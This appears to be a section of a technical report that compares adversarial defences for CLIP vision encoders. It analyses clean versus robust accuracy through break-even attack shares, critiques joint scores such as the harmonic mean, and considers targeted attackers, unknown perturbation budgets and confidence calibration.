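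The main examples use the held-out averages of the TeCoA and FARE encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues published only the accuracies, so the joint scores and break-even shares below were calculated for this report, as were the break-even shares based on other papers' results.

### Ruling out defences that lose on both measures

A plot of clean accuracy against robust accuracy shows which defences are dominated, meaning worse than another defence on both. No value of $p$ makes a dominated defence the best choice. At 2/255, FARE-4 (61.1% clean, 45.9% under attack) dominates TeCoA-2 and TeCoA-4. That leaves the original CLIP, FARE-2 and FARE-4, and the plot doesn't show which of them is best. It can also exaggerate small differences. At 4/255, FARE-4 still dominates TeCoA-4, although their robust accuracies are almost equal.

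Most methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, so comparing methods at one setting each isn't always enough. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) varies that setting for its own method, DBAT, and for TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Comparing them across settings showed that, on CIFAR-10, TRADES could not reach DBAT's clean accuracy without losing almost all its robust accuracy.

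### The break-even share

Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy by $L$ and raises robust accuracy by $G$. Expected accuracy then changes by $-(1-p)L+pG$, which is zero at

$$p^*=\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

The defence raises overall accuracy when the share of attacked inputs is above $p^*$. FARE-2 loses 6.1 points of clean accuracy against the original CLIP and gains 43.1 points on inputs attacked at 2/255, so $p^*=6.1/49.2$, or about 12%.

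| Encoder | $C$, $R$ at 2/255 | Plain average | Harmonic mean | $R/C$ | $p^*$ at 2/255 | $p^*$ at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1%, 0.0% | 36.6 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| FARE-2 | 67.0%, 43.1% | 55.1 | 52.5 | 0.64 | 12% | 23% |
| FARE-4 | 61.1%, 45.9% | 53.5 | 52.4 | 0.75 | 21% | 27% |
| TeCoA-2 | 60.0%, 43.6% | 51.8 | 50.5 | 0.73 | 23% | 33% |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.2%, 42.3% | 48.3 | 47.5 | 0.78 | 31% | 37% |

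The same formula can be used to compare two defences. FARE-4's clean accuracy is 5.9 points lower than FARE-2's and its robust accuracy at 2/255 is 2.8 points higher, so its combined accuracy is higher only when more than about 68% of inputs are attacked. At 4/255, its robust accuracy is 11.9 points higher and the threshold falls to 33%. The original CLIP is the best choice of the three when fewer than 12% of inputs are attacked at 2/255, or fewer than 23% at 4/255.

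The 68% is uncertain because it rests on a gain of only 2.8 points. Sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 60% to 78%, and leaving out PCAM, where the defended encoders are at chance, changes it to 73%. The table's break-even shares against the original CLIP are less uncertain, but they may be too low, because a stronger attack could lower a defence's robust accuracy but could hardly lower CLIP's 0.0%.

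The choice of defence also depends on the task. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) finds the usual loss of clean accuracy in zero-shot classification, but none when the encoders are used to judge which of two pictures looks more like a third. If the loss $L$ is zero and the defence adds any robustness, it is worth using at every $p$ above zero.

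### What the other scores assume

A weighted sum $(1-w)C+wR$ equals the expected accuracy when $p=w$. The plain average has $w=1/2$, so it equals the expected accuracy when attackers alter half of all inputs, which is a high share for most uses.

The harmonic mean of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$, $H=2CR/(C+R)$, is low whenever either accuracy is low. An undefended model with zero robust accuracy therefore scores zero, even if attacks are rare. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports the harmonic mean for CLIP defences. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* reports F1-robust, which is also meant to balance the two accuracies. FARE-2 and FARE-4 have harmonic means of 52.5 and 52.4 at 2/255, so the score can't separate them, although they suit very different users.

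The tie is no accident. A small gain in $R$ raises $H$ by $(C/R)^2$ times as much as an equal gain in $C$. Expected accuracy has the same exchange rate when

$$p=\frac{C^2}{C^2+R^2},$$

which is 71% for FARE-2 and 64% for FARE-4. These values lie on either side of the 68% at which the two encoders have equal expected accuracy. At 4/255 the implied shares rise to 91% and 78%, simply because robust accuracy is lower there. FARE-4 then leads by 42.3 to 31.4, yet a user who expects attacks on 30% of inputs would do slightly better with FARE-2 (53.1% right, compared with 52.5%).

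The defence with the highest harmonic mean can be the wrong choice at every value of $p$. Suppose three defences have clean and robust accuracies of 90% and 30%, 65% and 42%, and 50% and 50%. The second has the highest harmonic mean, but one of the other two always has higher expected accuracy.

The ratio $R/C$, the share of correct answers that survive an attack, is highest for TeCoA-4, although FARE-4 has higher clean and robust accuracy. A failed attack can also inflate the ratio. For the cross-entropy head that Liao and colleagues trained on ModelNet40's point clouds, it is 1.98 at 8/255, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1.

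*PushPull-Net* (2024), a paper on image corruptions rather than attacks, measures relative reductions in error instead. With $E$ for the clean error, $M$ for the error on corrupted images and a subscript 0 for the baseline model, its score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{E_0-E}{E_0}+\beta\,\frac{M_0-M}{M_0}\right).$$

With $\beta=1$ and attacks in place of corruptions, a point of clean accuracy counts 3.7 times as much as a point of robust accuracy, because CLIP's errors are 26.9% clean and 100% at 2/255. This is the same relative weighting as in expected accuracy at $p=21\%$. FARE-2 scores +10%, FARE-4 about +1% and TeCoA-2 −3%. *PushPull-Net* also considers $\beta=M_0/E_0$, to allow for the greater difficulty of improving robustness, but $M_0$ then cancels, so the ranking is the same as with the plain average.

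### The weights papers choose

Fu and colleagues use the plain average to compare versions of HPT-GPD. The full method scores 46.5, and the version without the loss for preserving generalization scores 45.2. Removing this loss lowers clean accuracy by 5.4 points and raises robust accuracy under PGD by 2.9 points, so the version without it would be the better choice if attackers altered more than 65% of inputs.

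Their results also show how much a joint score depends on the attack used to measure robust accuracy. With PGD, PMG-AFT averages 42.6 and the original CLIP 38.6, but with AutoAttack, CLIP is ahead by 30.8 to 30.4. PMG-AFT's break-even share roughly doubles, from 27% to 55%, although its weights are the same.

An average can also give a defence and an undefended model nearly the same score, even when most users would prefer one over the other. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) calls the plain average of clean and robust accuracy "Weighted Robust Accuracy" and uses it to pick the best checkpoint of each ordinary image classifier. On Tiny-ImageNet under AutoAttack, a TRADES classifier scores 32.56 (48.45% clean, 16.66% robust) and an undefended one scores 32.52 (65.03% clean, 0% robust).

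Liao and colleagues decide when to stop training a head using a score that weights clean accuracy by 0.25 and adversarial accuracy by 0.75, which amounts to assuming that three quarters of inputs are attacked. This weighting favours defended models, but on ImageNet their preferred cross-entropy head (without LoRA) still scores 19.5 at 8/255, compared with 21.0 for undefended UniBind, and it also scores lower at 2/255 and 4/255. On ESC-50's sounds, the head scores 46.3 and undefended UniBind 18.8, but the head would score lower there too if an adaptive attack reduced its robust accuracy below about 12%.

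### Errors with unequal costs

Expected accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. If a mistake on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as one on a clean input, the break-even share becomes

$$p^*=\frac{L}{L+kG}.$$

With $k=10$, FARE-2 becomes worth using when 1.4% of inputs are attacked instead of 12%, and FARE-4 overtakes it at 17% instead of 68% (both at 2/255). The formula can also be solved for $k$. If one input in a thousand is attacked, FARE-2 is worth using only if a mistake on an attacked input is at least 141 times as bad as an ordinary one. A ratio that high could be reasonable for a filter that keeps out illegal images, but not for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

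Errors can also be more harmful in some classes than in others. For a filter's owner, passing a prohibited image as harmless is much worse than flagging a harmless one as prohibited, but neither $C$ nor $R$ distinguishes these errors. For such a use, one should calculate the expected loss from the errors in each class and include the extra computation that a test-time defence requires.

### An attacker who chooses the inputs

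Robust accuracy assumes that the attacked inputs are a random sample. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (2020) calls this assumption unrealistic and proposes two other measures. One samples the attacked inputs according to importance weights, and the other also uses those weights when creating the attacks.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Zhang and colleagues, in the TRADES paper, split a model's error under attack into its ordinary error and a "boundary error". The boundary error is $C-R$, the share of inputs that the model gets right until someone attacks them. An attacker who may alter a share $p$ of inputs, and knows which ones will break, spends every attack on this group until it runs out. Accuracy is then

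$$\max(C-p,\ R).$$

At 2/255, the original CLIP is now best until $p$ reaches 27%, and above that, FARE-4 is best. FARE-2, which was best from 12% to 68% under random attacks, is never best. This is because a few well-aimed attacks do as much damage to a defended encoder as to an undefended one. A defence helps only once the attacker has run out of inputs that break it, and FARE-4 has fewer of these (15.2% of all inputs, compared with 23.9% for FARE-2).

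Real attackers may target one kind of input rather than total accuracy. Suppose clean inputs are spread over all 13 held-out datasets but every attack is on an aircraft picture. FARE-2 classifies only 5.9% of attacked aircraft pictures correctly at 2/255, so its break-even share rises from 12% to 51%.

Averages also hide weak classes within a single dataset. *WAT* (2023) finds a large gap between average and worst-class robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 classifier. In one test, raising the weakest class's weight in TRADES training from 0.05 to 0.15 improved worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% but lowered the average by 0.09%, so someone choosing by the average would have rejected the change.

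### An unknown budget

A defender rarely knows how large the perturbations will be. In *TIMA*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested three earlier methods against perturbations far larger than the 1/255 used in training. LAAT, the only one not yet described, moves the class names' text embeddings further apart. The averages cover 14 datasets, including the tuning dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, but leaving it out doesn't change the methods' ranking under attack.

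| Encoder | Clean accuracy | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | 56.2% | 29.9% | 5.4% |
| TeCoA | 53.8% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| LAAT | 47.8% | 26.1% | 11.7% |

At 1/255, PMG-AFT beats TeCoA and LAAT on both clean and robust accuracy. At 8/255 the robust ranking reverses, and the best of the three depends on the share of inputs that are attacked. PMG-AFT is best below 45%, TeCoA between 45% and 64%, and LAAT above 64%. These exact thresholds are not very reliable, because the attack looks weak, given that the original CLIP keeps 6.6% accuracy at 8/255, more than PMG-AFT. TIMA, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, beats all three at both budgets, scoring 32.7% under attack at 1/255 and 21.7% at 8/255.

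Averaging robust accuracy over the budgets makes sense if different attackers face different limits. For FARE-2 and FARE-4, an even mixture of attacks at 2/255 and 4/255 gives a break-even share of 45%, compared with 68% at 2/255 alone and 33% at 4/255 alone. If a single attacker can use 4/255, that attacker has no reason to stop at 2/255, so the defender should use only the robust accuracy at 4/255.

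A user who can't estimate $p$ either could compare each encoder's worst regret, which is the furthest it can fall behind the best choice for the actual conditions. At 2/255, FARE-2 trails by at most 6.1 points (when there are no attacks) and FARE-4 by at most 12.0. At 4/255, the figures are 11.9 and 12.0. FARE-2 is therefore safer if the budget is certain to be small, but if both budgets are possible, the worst regrets are almost equal, and even a rough estimate of the attack rate would be more useful than a more sophisticated formula.

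### Confidence, which accuracy leaves out

Suppose two encoders each get 45 of 100 attacked images right, and the system sends every prediction below 80% confidence to a person for review. If 50 of the first encoder's 55 errors fall below that threshold, five errors go unreviewed. If only five of the second encoder's errors fall below it, 50 go unreviewed. Both encoders have the same robust accuracy, and if their clean accuracies also match, they get the same result on every joint score above.

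Lu and colleagues found that attacks can make CLIP both wrong and more certain. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, its uncertainty was often lower on attacked images than on clean ones, under both the AutoAttack and CW attacks. They saw the same trend on several other datasets.

To measure uncertainty, they treat each class's cosine similarity $c_k$ as evidence $\alpha_k=e^{(1+c_k)/0.07}$. For $K$ classes, one of their measures is

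$$\frac{K}{\sum_k\alpha_k+K},$$

which falls as total evidence grows. An attack that raises a wrong class's cosine can therefore reduce uncertainty. With two classes, suppose the right one drops from 0.30 to 0.20 and the wrong one climbs from 0.20 to 0.40. Total evidence grows about 3.6-fold, and the measured uncertainty shrinks to little more than a quarter. A softmax would miss part of this, because it depends only on the differences between the scores and not on their overall level.

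The UCAT training method matches the full pattern of evidence, including its total, between clean and attacked images. Its reported results are much better calibration and competitive robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) plots each image's clean confidence against its confidence under attack, before and after fine-tuning.

For a system that refers doubtful cases to people, the useful figure is the share of attacked inputs that it gets wrong with confidence above its threshold. A tester should measure this with an attack that aims for confident errors, because an attacker who knows the threshold would keep altering the input until the system's confidence in a wrong prediction passed it.
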